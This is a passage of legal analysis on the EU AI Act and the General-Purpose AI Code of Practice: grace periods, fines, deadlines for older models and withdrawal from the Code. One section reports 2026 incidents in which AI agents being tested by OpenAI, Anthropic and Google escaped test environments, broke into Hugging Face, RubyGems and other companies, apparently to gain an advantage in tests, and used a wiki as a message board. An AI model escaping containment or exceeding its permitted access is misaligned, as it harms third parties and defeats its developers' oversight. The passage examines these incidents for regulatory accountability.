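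Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the Act for the news service MLex, expected the Commission to act sooner. He told Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, that it could start sending requests for information in September 2025 and open a full investigation once its powers took effect. Under Article 113, any request before then could only have been informal. The Commission sent the first formal requests in August 2026.

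The Commission had some powers in the first year. It could decide which models posed systemic risk, and in its guidelines it told companies preparing to release such models to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025. Article 53 also obliged providers to give the AI Office their technical documentation if it asked. A provider that refused would have infringed the Act but would have faced no consequences at the time.

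### The Commission's two promises

The Commission told signatories on two web pages that it would be patient with them while they put the Code into practice. The version in its questions and answers about the Code is more generous than the version on its page about signing the Code.

| | Questions and answers | Page about signing |
|---|---|---|
| Will the AI Office treat late signatories as having broken their commitments? | It "will not" | It "will not necessarily" |
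| Will it reproach them for violating the Act? | No | Not mentioned |
| How long does the promise last? | The first year from 2 August 2025 | No end date |
| What reason does the Commission give? | None | The Code had appeared only recently |

Both versions concern signatories that "do not fully implement all commitments immediately after signing". That describes a company still putting a measure in place, such as the Commission's example of one that needs eight months to install the cybersecurity precautions in Commitment 6. It does not obviously describe a company that decided never to install them, or one that installed them and later switched them off to save money. Both versions also say the AI Office will regard signatories that are late in implementing commitments as acting in good faith, but a company that never meant to keep its commitments was not acting in good faith.

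The page about signing gives no end date for the grace period, so a company that signs today could argue that it gets one of its own. But the Commission was patient because the Code was new, and the Code is now well over a year old. The page also covers only broken commitments, so it does not protect the company from a finding that it infringed the Act.

Companies that did not sign received no such promise, but the European Commission accepted in its guidelines that any provider might at first be unable to carry out all the measures in a code "or alternative adequate measures". It invited providers that foresaw difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. A company about to release its first model with systemic risk could expect "particular consideration", whether or not it had signed.

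### How the arrangement came about

According to Bertuzzi in Jahangir, the Commission first offered the grace period in private meetings with model providers and acknowledged it only after press reports. He saw it as a way to collect signatures. European and American technology companies were calling for a delay to the Act, and the Commission needed to show that the law did not hinder innovation. Signatures from leading developers would be the best evidence. Refusing to sign, he said, would be "putting a target on your back".

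On this account, the Commission was offering lenient treatment in exchange for political support, and critics had reason to object. Scannell and Moore, partners at William Fry, objected most pointedly, describing a two-tier system that favoured signatories.

The best defence of the arrangement is that no company could build a new security programme in the time available. The Commission published the Code 23 days before the obligations started to apply, and its guidelines eight days after the Code. The Commission was partly to blame, since it published the Code more than two months late. The Commission was hardly ready either. Bertuzzi pointed out that the AI Office had spent almost a year looking for a manager for its safety unit and still had no lead scientist.

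### Cooperation and the Mythos talks

Mätzler, who dealt with the AI Office on behalf of providers, called supervision in the first year "very cooperative". Signatories could discuss the Code in the Signatory Taskforce, and the AI Office also met some companies individually. ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the AI Office had held regular technical meetings with Anthropic about the Code since August 2025.

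The talks over Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, show how far this cooperation could go without legal powers. In April 2026 the Commission said it was discussing the company's models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. According to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier added that under the Code there was "an obligation to assess and mitigate risks" from a service that might or might not reach Europe. This was imprecise, because the duty comes from Article 55 and binds only providers that place models on the EU market.

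OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while the Commission's talks with Anthropic continued, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission had already had "four or five meetings" with Anthropic, but that its discussions with the two companies were "at different stages". The article also reports that the Commission had not yet used its power to classify models as posing systemic risk.

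At the end of May, Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco to ask Anthropic in person for access to its Mythos model (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). In June, a US export order cut off ENISA's access, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept theirs (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

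ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The first year had ended by then. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months, but the talks had begun by April. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The approach of August may also have helped, since he had said in the spring that the Commission would make sure it got access, if it needed it, once its powers took effect that month.

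None of this shows that Anthropic broke a commitment. Before August 2026 the Commission had no formal power to demand access to any model, and the US government caused part of the delay.

### Can the Commission now fine a company for the first year?

Suppose a signatory released a model in October 2025. In March 2026 the model contributed to someone's death, and the company did not report this to the AI Office until May. The company missed the Code's 10-day limit, and two months is almost certainly an "undue delay" under Article 55. It therefore infringed the Act, but the infringement ended before the Commission had the power to impose fines.

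The limitation period would not protect the company. Article 10 of the implementing regulation gives the European Commission five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine, in this case until May 2031. But a limitation period only restricts a power that another rule grants. The Commission still needs a legal basis for fining conduct that took place before Article 101 applied, and it cannot create one in an implementing regulation.

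Such a basis is hard to find in EU law. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a heavier penalty than the one "applicable at the time" of the offence. Article 49 refers to criminal offences, but the Court of Justice applied the same principle to competition fines in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005). It had already held in *Könecke* (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. No fine under Article 101 of the AI Act was applicable in May 2026.

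The Commission could reply that providers had enough warning, because the EU published Article 101 in July 2024 and every provider knew that the Act imposed duties from August 2025 and fines from August 2026. The companies in *Dansk Rørindustri* lost for a similar reason, since they should have foreseen that the Commission might raise its fines. But those companies broke a rule that already carried fines, and only the amounts changed. In *ArcelorMittal Luxembourg* (2011), the Court let the Commission use a new procedure to fine a steel company for an old cartel, partly because the treaty in force during the cartel already provided for fines. A provider that filed a late report in May 2026 can argue that its breach carried no fine at the time.

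Paragraph 115 of the guidelines supports the same conclusion. In it, the European Commission says that from 2 August 2026 it will use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". The natural reading is that this covers companies that were still in breach when the powers took effect and any that fell into breach later, but not a company that was late and had caught up by July 2026.

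### Breaches that continued past August 2026

The answer changes if the company in the example never reported the death. Its duty to report did not lapse after a few weeks, so it was still in breach on 2 August 2026 and the Commission can fine it for the time since then. The same applies to a provider that released a model in October 2025 and still has no copyright policy. For continuing or repeated conduct, the five-year period starts only when the conduct stops.

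Many breaches of the Act continue after a model is released. The European Commission says in its guidelines that providers must keep documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously throughout a model's life. A developer that released a model in late 2025 after inadequate safety testing, and has not tested it properly since, is therefore still failing to assess the risks.

The size of the fine depends partly on how long the infringement lasted, and it is less clear whether the Commission can count the months before August 2026. In *Rohlena v. Czech Republic* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights allowed a conviction for a continuing offence to include acts from before that offence existed in law, but those acts were already punishable under other provisions. Model providers faced no comparable fine in the first year, so it would be safer for the Commission to count from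 2 August 2026.

Events from the first year can still be evidence. If an engineer warned the board in January 2026 that the company had no system for reporting incidents, and it still had none that September, the warning helps to show that the later infringement was intentional. The Commission can also ask about the first year in a formal request for information, and it could fine the company for a false answer because that would be new conduct. The ban on retroactive penalties also doesn't prevent the Commission from ordering a company to correct a breach that began in 2025, because an order to comply is not a penalty.

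Whether a breach has finished or is continuing may matter for the AI agent break-ins of July 2026, which took place in the last weeks of the first year. The EU is investigating the break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Once the five years start running, the Commission can restart them by taking almost any formal step. Article 10 of the implementing regulation lists requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. For example, if a company ended an infringement on 15 August 2026 and received a request about it on 24 August, the Commission would have until August 2031. Later steps could restart the period again, but it expires after ten years at the latest, not counting time that a case spends before the Court of Justice.

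Companies may dispute whether the letters of August 2026 restarted the period. The letters contained general questions, whereas the European Commission's regulation refers to steps taken for an investigation "in respect of" particular conduct. A question about copyright policies would probably restart the period for a missing policy, but it seems less likely to do so for a late incident report that nobody had asked about.

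### Could a signatory rely on the promises in court?

A signatory facing a fine for conduct in its first year could also argue that the Commission had promised not to penalise it. EU law protects legitimate expectations. Under the test the Court of Justice applied in *Kahla Thüringen Porzellan* (2010), a company can rely on an assurance from an EU institution if it was precise, unconditional and consistent, and came from an authorised and reliable source. The institution must also have been legally free to give the assurance.

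The questions and answers meet part of this test. The European Commission published them itself, and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act" is fairly precise. The Commission was probably free to say it, since Article 101 states that it "may" impose fines and so leaves it a choice. (It could not have released companies from Articles 53 and 55, and it did not claim to.)

The assurance was less clearly unconditional, because it assumed good faith and did not say how late a company could be. Its main weakness is that one page said "will not" while the other said "will not necessarily", and a careful lawyer would have relied on the second. The Commission could have removed the difference when it updated the questions and answers on 20 July 2026, but it kept the stronger promise.

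A signatory may never need to argue good faith to avoid a fine for first-year delays, because the ban on retroactive penalties probably protects it already. The argument is more useful if the Commission uses those delays against the company in some other way. Suppose a signatory took until June 2026 to finish its security measures and then suffered a security breach in October. If the Commission cited the slow start as a sign of negligence, the company could fairly answer that the AI Office had promised to treat such delays as good faith.

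No signatory can use the promises to excuse a breach after 1 August 2026. Directly after the stronger promise, the Commission warns that it will enforce full compliance with fines from 2 August 2026.

### Which models have until August 2027?

The grace period still has about eight months left for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025, although The Next Web announced on 3 August 2026 that it "is over". Article 111(3) requires providers of these models to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not move this deadline.

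Whether a model gets the extra time depends on when the provider first made it available in the EU. A model launched in the United States in May 2025 and in the EU that September counts as new and had to comply from its first day in the EU. The extra time applies to each model separately, so a provider with one model from 2024 and another from 2026 has to comply fully for the second while it is still preparing the first.

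Article 111(3) sets no milestones before the deadline, although the phrase "take the necessary steps" could be read as requiring steady progress. In its questions and answers, the European Commission says only that older models must comply by 2 August 2027. A provider that starts work in June 2027 is taking a foolish risk, but the Commission would struggle to show that the provider had infringed the Act before August.

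### Do updates end the extra time?

Providers update their models constantly, so the value of the deadline depends on when an updated model counts as a new one. In July 2025 Bertuzzi told Jahangir that this was unclear. Five days after the interview appeared, the European Commission clarified the point in its guidelines, in providers' favour.

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a huge amount of data. Anything the provider later builds on that run, before or after release, is still the same model. The Commission also states in its guidelines that the 2027 deadline covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

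A provider could therefore take a model from May 2025, train it further in early 2027 to make it much better at programming, sell it under a new name and still have until August 2027 to comply. A new pre-training run would produce a new model with no extra time, even if the provider kept the old name. The rule covers only work by the provider or on its behalf, so a different company that altered the model enough to become a provider itself could not assume that the old date still applied.

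The wording of Article 111 supports the Commission. Under its second paragraph, most high-risk AI systems already on the market lose their exemption if their design changes significantly. The third paragraph, which covers general-purpose models, has no such condition, and the legislators would presumably have included one if they had wanted one.

The result is still generous to providers. Later training can make a model far more capable and even push the total computing power used to train it above the threshold for systemic risk. The model would then join the stricter class, but the 2027 deadline in Article 111(3) applies to all "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", which seems to include the extra duties in Article 55. Outsiders also seldom know which pre-training run a product is based on, so the AI Office has to ask the provider.

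The Court of Justice could still decide that a thorough overhaul creates a new model. A provider that had followed the guidelines would then have a stronger claim to legitimate expectations than a signatory relying on the first-year promises, because the Commission adopted a detailed definition in a formal document and applied it to everyone. But the claim could still fail, because the guidelines also require each case to be assessed individually.

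### Relief from retraining

Some failings in older models cannot be undone. A company that gathered web pages in 2023 may have ignored opt-outs or kept no record of where its data came from. To remove that material, it might have to retrain the model from scratch or attempt "unlearning", altering the trained model so that it no longer reflects particular data.

The European Commission does not insist on this. Under paragraph 111 of the guidelines, a provider of an older model need not retrain it or make it unlearn anything in any of these cases:

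- it is not possible to do so for things the company did in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is not available;
- recovering the information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must clearly disclose and justify each gap in its copyright policy and in its public summary of training content. This relief has no end date, so it will continue after the August 2027 deadline. But a company that leaves the year 2023 out of its summary without saying so does not qualify, and from August 2027 the Commission could treat the omission as an infringement of Article 53.

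The relief is also limited to the AI Act. The Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to other EU laws, so a photographer whose pictures are in the training data can still sue for copyright infringement.

### Breaking a commitment over an older model

A signatory can break a commitment on an older model before August 2027 without infringing the Act. For example, suppose a company has sold a language model in the EU since May 2025 and signed the Code that July. If a downstream provider asks for documentation in December 2026 and the company takes 60 days to send it, the company breaks the Code's 14-day limit. The same delay might well breach Article 53 for a new model, but the company does not yet have to comply with that article for this one.

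The company might even deny that it broke the Code, arguing that a commitment exists to show that a company is meeting an obligation, and that here the obligation is not yet due. The European Commission gives this argument some support in its guidelines, where it says that commitments became relevant to compliance only once the Act's obligations applied. Parts of the Code also make little sense for older models. For example, a company cannot send the AI Office a report "before placing a model on the market" if the model was already on the market before the Code existed.

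The downstream provider's complaint to the Commission would probably fail until August 2027, because it has to allege an infringement of the Act, not just a broken commitment. The provider could still fairly argue that the company signed the Code without reservation and should keep its word.

A model's age does not excuse a breach of measures that apply to the whole company. If a signatory's crawler ignores robots.txt today, it is probably collecting data for the next model, and the copyright policy for that model must already satisfy Article 53. If old and new models are stored on the same badly protected servers, the company is failing to protect the new ones.

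### Can the Commission already investigate older models?

The Commission can probably request information about older models now. Its power to do so under Article 91 has applied since 2 August 2026, and neither that article nor Article 111(3) makes an exception for these models. Article 111(3) gives companies time to prepare documents, policies and safeguards, and answering a request does not take two years of preparation. It would therefore be unconvincing for a provider to argue that answering is one of "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" and can wait until 2027.

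If the Commission asks for technical documentation that the provider has not yet written and does not yet have to write, the provider can say so. It would be unwise, though, to refuse to say when the model first reached the EU market or which pre-training run it came from, because the Commission needs those facts to decide whether the provider has until 2027 to comply. If the provider gave a false date to gain time, the Commission could fine it for that answer straight away.

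The Commission can also test the most capable older models for systemic risks, require mitigation, and restrict or withdraw them. These powers depend on the danger a model poses, not on whether its provider is late with its duties, so the 2027 deadline should not block them. But the Commission cannot yet order the provider of an older model to comply with Article 53, or fine it for not having done so.

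The table applies these rules to three models, each named by the month in which its provider first offered it in the EU.

| Model | 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 to 1 August 2027 | From 2 August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Nothing. The provider has time to comply, and the Commission has no enforcement powers. | Probably requests for information, with fines for false answers. If the model has systemic risk, also testing and measures against serious risks. No fines under Articles 53 and 55. | All obligations, with fines. The provider need not retrain the model if it qualifies for the relief and explains the gaps. |
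| October 2025 | Nothing, although the obligations apply. | All obligations, with fines for breaches that begin or continue on or after 2 August 2026. Probably no fines for breaches that ended earlier. | No change. |
| September 2026 | Not yet on the market. | All obligations from the day of release, with fines. | No change. |

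## What do the 2026 AI agent break-ins show about the gap between the Code and the Act?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have broken commitments in the Code in 2026, when AI agents they were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Whether they also infringed the AI Act depends largely on which models were involved. The Code's safety commitments apply while a company is still developing a model, but the Act excludes much of the testing before release. By early December 2026 the Commission had not formally accused either company of breaking the Code or the Act.

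### The break-ins

An AI agent is a model equipped to carry out tasks on a computer by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that two models were involved, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. The agents were apparently trying to gain an advantage in the test.

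Anthropic announced at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations (Fortune, 2026). An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, adds details that would matter legally if correct. It says Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs on 23 July and found that the earliest incident dated from April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model.

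More cases emerged in September. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki from Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September, researchers described an attack that OpenAI agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the programming language Ruby. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google then said a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test. MLex also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models.

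OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are signatories, so an accident in testing could break their commitments. Meta made none to break.

### The AI Office's response

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers took effect. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers at that stage. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in "has been silence".

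The Commission took a sharper tone over the next six weeks. The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026) reports that Virkkunen called for AI to operate within security constraints. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", as Cornelißen records. The Commission would not say then whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received any of the formal requests it sent in August.

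Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the break-ins. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October.

Virkkunen made three statements on the subject that month:

- On 9 October she told the scientific panel that the first requests asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The panel was holding a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, as the European Commission notes on its page about the panel.
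- In an interview published the same day, she said that the Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models" (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)).
- In Dublin on 14 October, she said the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act.

The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are not formal proceedings, although Euronews described them as an investigation. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The rest of the case depends on whether that theory can overcome the Act's research exclusion.

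### Did the companies break their commitments?

Three parts of the Safety and Security chapter are relevant: risk assessment and mitigation, security, and incident reporting.

Signatories promise to assess systemic risks and put safety mitigations in place "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. Loss of control and cyber offence are two of the four risks that every signatory must assess. A company would have broken these commitments if it let an agent with strong hacking skills run in a test environment without considering whether the agent could get out.

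A break-in does not prove that this happened. The Code requires companies to test for dangerous abilities using methods that draw out everything the model can do, so a test of hacking skills will involve a model that can hack. But the same requirement makes containment part of competent testing, and a company that planned the test should have planned for an escape.

The best public evidence against OpenAI comes from *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly set up this panel, which is separate from the Commission's own. The panel's "default interpretation" of the Hugging Face incident is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". That points to poor mitigation, but the panel was not applying the Code, and its conclusion concerns only this incident. There is less public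 evidence about Anthropic's precautions.

The Code also requires a signatory to update its report on a model if events have seriously undermined its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. An escape during testing could undermine those reasons, even for a similar model already on sale. The updates go to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic made them.

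Commitment 6, on security, mainly protects a model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, rather than protecting other companies against the model. It therefore fits the break-ins less well than its name suggests. It would clearly be relevant if an agent had copied its own parameters to an outside server, but the public accounts of the Hugging Face case describe an intrusion, not a stolen model. The failure to contain the agents is easier to treat as a breach of the commitment on safety mitigations.

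Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for the first incident report. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report | In the Act's definition of a serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days | Not by name |
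| Death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The five-day deadline most obviously applies to a break-in. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident by the time Anthropic began its review on 23 July, so OpenAI's first report was due by 28 July at the latest. Anthropic must have identified its own incidents between 23 and 31 July, which puts its deadline between 28 July and 5 August. Anthropic took three months to find the April incident, but that would not by itself make a report on it late, because the five days start when the company learns of the incident. The delay does raise the question of how well Anthropic was tracking incidents, which is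 also part of the commitment.

Neither company's public announcement counts as a report to the AI Office. Cornelißen records the Commission confirming only one report, which concerns the Graz wiki. The Commission confirmed it on 7 September, two days after OpenAI's public statement, but Regnier refused to say when it had arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks, so if the report arrived in September and the incident was serious enough to need one, OpenAI missed the deadline by a wide margin. The incident may not have been serious enough, because agents leaving messages on a wiki is a much smaller matter than agents breaking into a company. OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution.

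Regnier also hinted at dissatisfaction with the quality of incident reports, saying that they "are not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they intend to take.

### What the research exclusion covers

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Such work must still comply with other EU laws, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

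Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny. He said the legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service.

He is right about the last point. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

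An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a narrower view of when the Act can be enforced than Virkkunen's remark about the whole life cycle suggests. "We won't enforce in the testing phase", the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU.

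The comparison makes good sense as policy but is weaker as a reading of Article 2(8). Legislators could safely exempt laboratory experiments because those experiments do not affect outsiders, and that reason no longer holds once an agent has broken into another company. But the article's exemption ends when a model is placed on the market, and a model can affect the market without being placed on it. Similarly, a car that crashes through a factory wall and hits a pedestrian has affected the public, but the manufacturer has not begun to sell it.

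The sentence on real-world testing gives the Commission a stronger argument, since the agents did end up acting on real computers, but the break-ins do not fit the Act's definition. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. That describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on real patients, rather than an agent leaving a simulated environment against its developer's wishes.

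The Commission could argue that the definition covers only AI systems, so the phrase should have a wider meaning where Article 2(8) applies it to models. It could add that EU courts usually read exceptions narrowly. A company facing a fine would answer that a penalty needs a clear legal basis, and that this one would depend on giving a defined term a second meaning. That argument would be even stronger if the company had tried to contain the agents. If it had knowingly given them open internet access, the Commission could more plausibly say that the company had chosen to test them in the real world.

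### Models already on the EU market

Article 2(8) excludes only what happens before a model is placed on the EU market. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when its agents broke into Hugging Face, the exclusion did not cover the test, and Article 55 applied in full. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 if Anthropic had placed them on the EU market before their incidents.

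Sol's flagship status does not show when it reached customers in the EU, although flagships are usually on sale. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to say which model versions are available there.

The Commission would still have to prove an infringement. Article 55(1)(b) requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether they come from the model's "development", its release on the market or the way people use it. This duty to take proper precautions does not make the provider liable for every accident, so the Commission would have to identify a risk the provider should have assessed or a safeguard it should have had in place.

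OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach "unprecedented", which could become part of its defence, since a company is hardly negligent for failing to prevent what nobody could foresee. But Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, says researchers had long warned of the conditions that led to the break-in, and the Code had required signatories to assess loss of control since 2025. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems two months earlier, so if OpenAI knew about that attack before July, it already had evidence of the risk from its own agents.

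The company might also argue that breaking into a few organisations is not a systemic risk, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. But Article 55 covers "possible" risks, and the Commission would not have to show that one incident was systemic. The incident would be evidence of how the provider had assessed a larger danger, such as many agents escaping at once. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU cites this duty to assess and mitigate risks when it argues that the Act is strong enough.

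Late reporting does not easily amount to an infringement of the Act. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list a serious cybersecurity breach among the harms. The Commission would have to show that the breach led to one of the listed harms. It could point to a violation of EU rules protecting fundamental rights if the intruders reached personal data, for example, or to serious harm to property if they damaged a company's systems.

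Paragraph 103 of the Commission's guidelines supports a broader duty, because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches connected with a model or its infrastructure in what providers should report under Article 55. The provider could reply that the paragraph is mainly about attacks on a model, and that guidelines cannot expand a definition in the Act. So a signatory that reported a harmless intrusion on day 12 would have broken the Code's five-day limit but might not have infringed the Act.

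### Models not yet on the EU market

For an unreleased model, the company has a defence besides Article 2(8), because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes research models and prototypes. If the unnamed research model in Anthropic's tests falls outside the definition, Article 55 does not apply to it.

The Commission's main reply is based on the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b). It would be odd for the Act to require providers to assess risks that stem from development if it did not apply before release. The recitals also support this reading. Recital 110 says that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life, and under recital 114 providers should evaluate models "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk,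 and a provider can learn this during training.

The two sets of provisions can be reconciled. A provider may have to assess the risks of development, but it must have done so only by the time it places the model on the market. On this reading, a company that mishandles a test in July and never releases the model does not infringe Article 55. If it releases the model in October without having dealt properly with what the test revealed, it infringes the Act then. This reading gives effect to the word "development" while preserving the research exclusion, and it is probably the safest one for the Commission to rely on.

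It would leave a gap between the Code and the Act, because between July and October the signatory could be breaking its commitments on risk mitigation while the AI Office had no grounds to fine it. The gap is smaller for a model the company never plans to release, because the company can argue that the Code, which uses the Act's definitions, does not cover such a model either.

One way around the exclusion for some unreleased models is the guidelines' rule that a pre-training run and everything built on it count as one model. If the second OpenAI model was a new version built on the same run as one already sold in the EU, the Commission could argue that OpenAI was testing a released model. But the same rule could help OpenAI if the run was old enough for the 2027 deadline to apply.

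The other concerns a company's internal use of its own model. Recital 97 says the obligations should not apply to purely internal processes unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of natural persons. The guidelines therefore treat internal use that affects people's rights in the EU as placing a model on the market. If an escaped agent read the private data of Hugging Face users in France, the Commission might argue that the company's internal use had affected their rights. That would be a bold argument, because the passage seems to be meant for uses such as screening job applicants, where the company intends to affect people, rather than for tests that go wrong.

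### The facts that would decide the matter

Most of the legal dispute would shrink if the following facts became public.

| Fact | What it would decide |
|---|---|
| When each model first reached the EU market | Whether the research exclusion applies |
| Which pre-training run each model came from | Whether an unreleased version counts as a released model, and whether the 2027 deadline applies |
| What the company knew about earlier escapes, and how it contained the test | Whether it assessed and mitigated the risk properly, and whether it was negligent |
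| What the agents reached or damaged, and whether this affected people or organisations in the EU | Whether the break-in was a serious incident under the Act |
| When staff learned of each break-in, and when the AI Office received a report | Whether the company met the five-day limit and avoided undue delay |
| Whether the company later released the model in the EU, and with what changes | Whether an infringement arose on release |

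OpenAI and Anthropic hold nearly all of this information. Either company could object that the Commission may not ask about activities the Act does not cover. But the Commission cannot tell whether the exclusion in Article 2(8) applies until it knows which models the company tested and when it released them, so at least those questions should be legitimate. A company relying on the exclusion will have to supply the release dates anyway.

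The break-ins happened in April, May and July, before the Commission had the power to fine. To fine the company, it would also need to find a failure that continued after 1 August, such as a test environment the company had still not secured.

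## What happens when a signatory withdraws or signs only part of the Code?

A signatory can leave the Code at any time, but it remains bound by the AI Act and liable for earlier infringements. After leaving, it must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act. A company that signs only some chapters must do the same for the obligations covered by the chapters it leaves out.

### How a signatory leaves

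In its only sentence of guidance on withdrawal, the European Commission states that a signatory "may withdraw their signature to the Code at any time". The guidance sets no notice period or required form and does not specify when a withdrawal takes effect.

The Commission dealt with withdrawal more carefully in its 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, a company leaves that code by emailing a letter from an executive at the same level as the one who signed it. A company leaving the General-Purpose AI Code would be wise to do the same, since an email from a junior employee might leave it unclear whether the company had left. The withdrawal date matters too, because missing a deadline in the Code breaks a commitment only if the company has not yet withdrawn.

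The guidance does not require anyone to announce a withdrawal. A customer that chose a model partly because its provider had signed the Code might never learn that the provider had withdrawn.

### Can the AI Office remove a signatory?

The Act gives the AI Office no express power to expel a signatory that breaks its commitments, and the Commission does not claim one in its guidance. By contrast, Article 41 of the GDPR requires the body that monitors a code of conduct to act against members that infringe the code, which may include suspending or excluding them.

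The AI Office can manage without such a power. The European Commission's guidelines link the benefits of the Code to "signing and implementing" it, so a company that signs and then ignores its commitments has a weak claim to them. The AI Office can ask that company for the same explanations it asks of non-signatories, and question it just as often. The company would still be a signatory in name and could presumably keep any seat it had on the Signatory Taskforce, which is open to signatories that choose to join (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*).

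The Commission could also delete the company's name from its public list. That would embarrass the company but would not cancel its signature.

### Duties outside the Code

A signatory that withdraws from the Code clearly must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance under Article 53(4), as Meta must, and also under Article 55(2) if its model has systemic risk. It is debatable whether a signatory that only drops a measure has to do the same.

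The report that the European Commission expects from such a provider can be a gap analysis, a point-by-point comparison with the Code. For example, a provider might write that it usually sends documentation within 18 days, not the Code's limit of 14, and explain why its customers can still meet their own duties. For the complaints procedure in the Copyright chapter, it might argue that Article 53 does not require one.

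The guidelines refer to measures the provider has already implemented, while the European Commission's page on submitting documents refers to how the provider "intends" to comply, which suits a company that has only just left the Code. Neither sets a deadline, but a departing signatory should have its report ready on the day it withdraws, because from then on it can no longer rely on the Code to show compliance.

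A company may use a format other than a gap analysis, but it risks infringing Article 53(4) if it provides no explanation at all.

Providers outside the Code can expect closer questioning, which may extend to how they have modified their models. The AI Office has less need to question a company that left the Code recently, since it already has the company's safety framework and model reports, but those documents will soon be out of date.

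A company can also withdraw but continue to follow the Code. Its gap analysis would show no gaps, and the Commission would struggle to reject measures it had assessed as adequate. A company that objects to only one or two measures could drop those, keep the rest, and defend its choice under the Act, so much of its compliance work would stay the same.

### What survives a withdrawal

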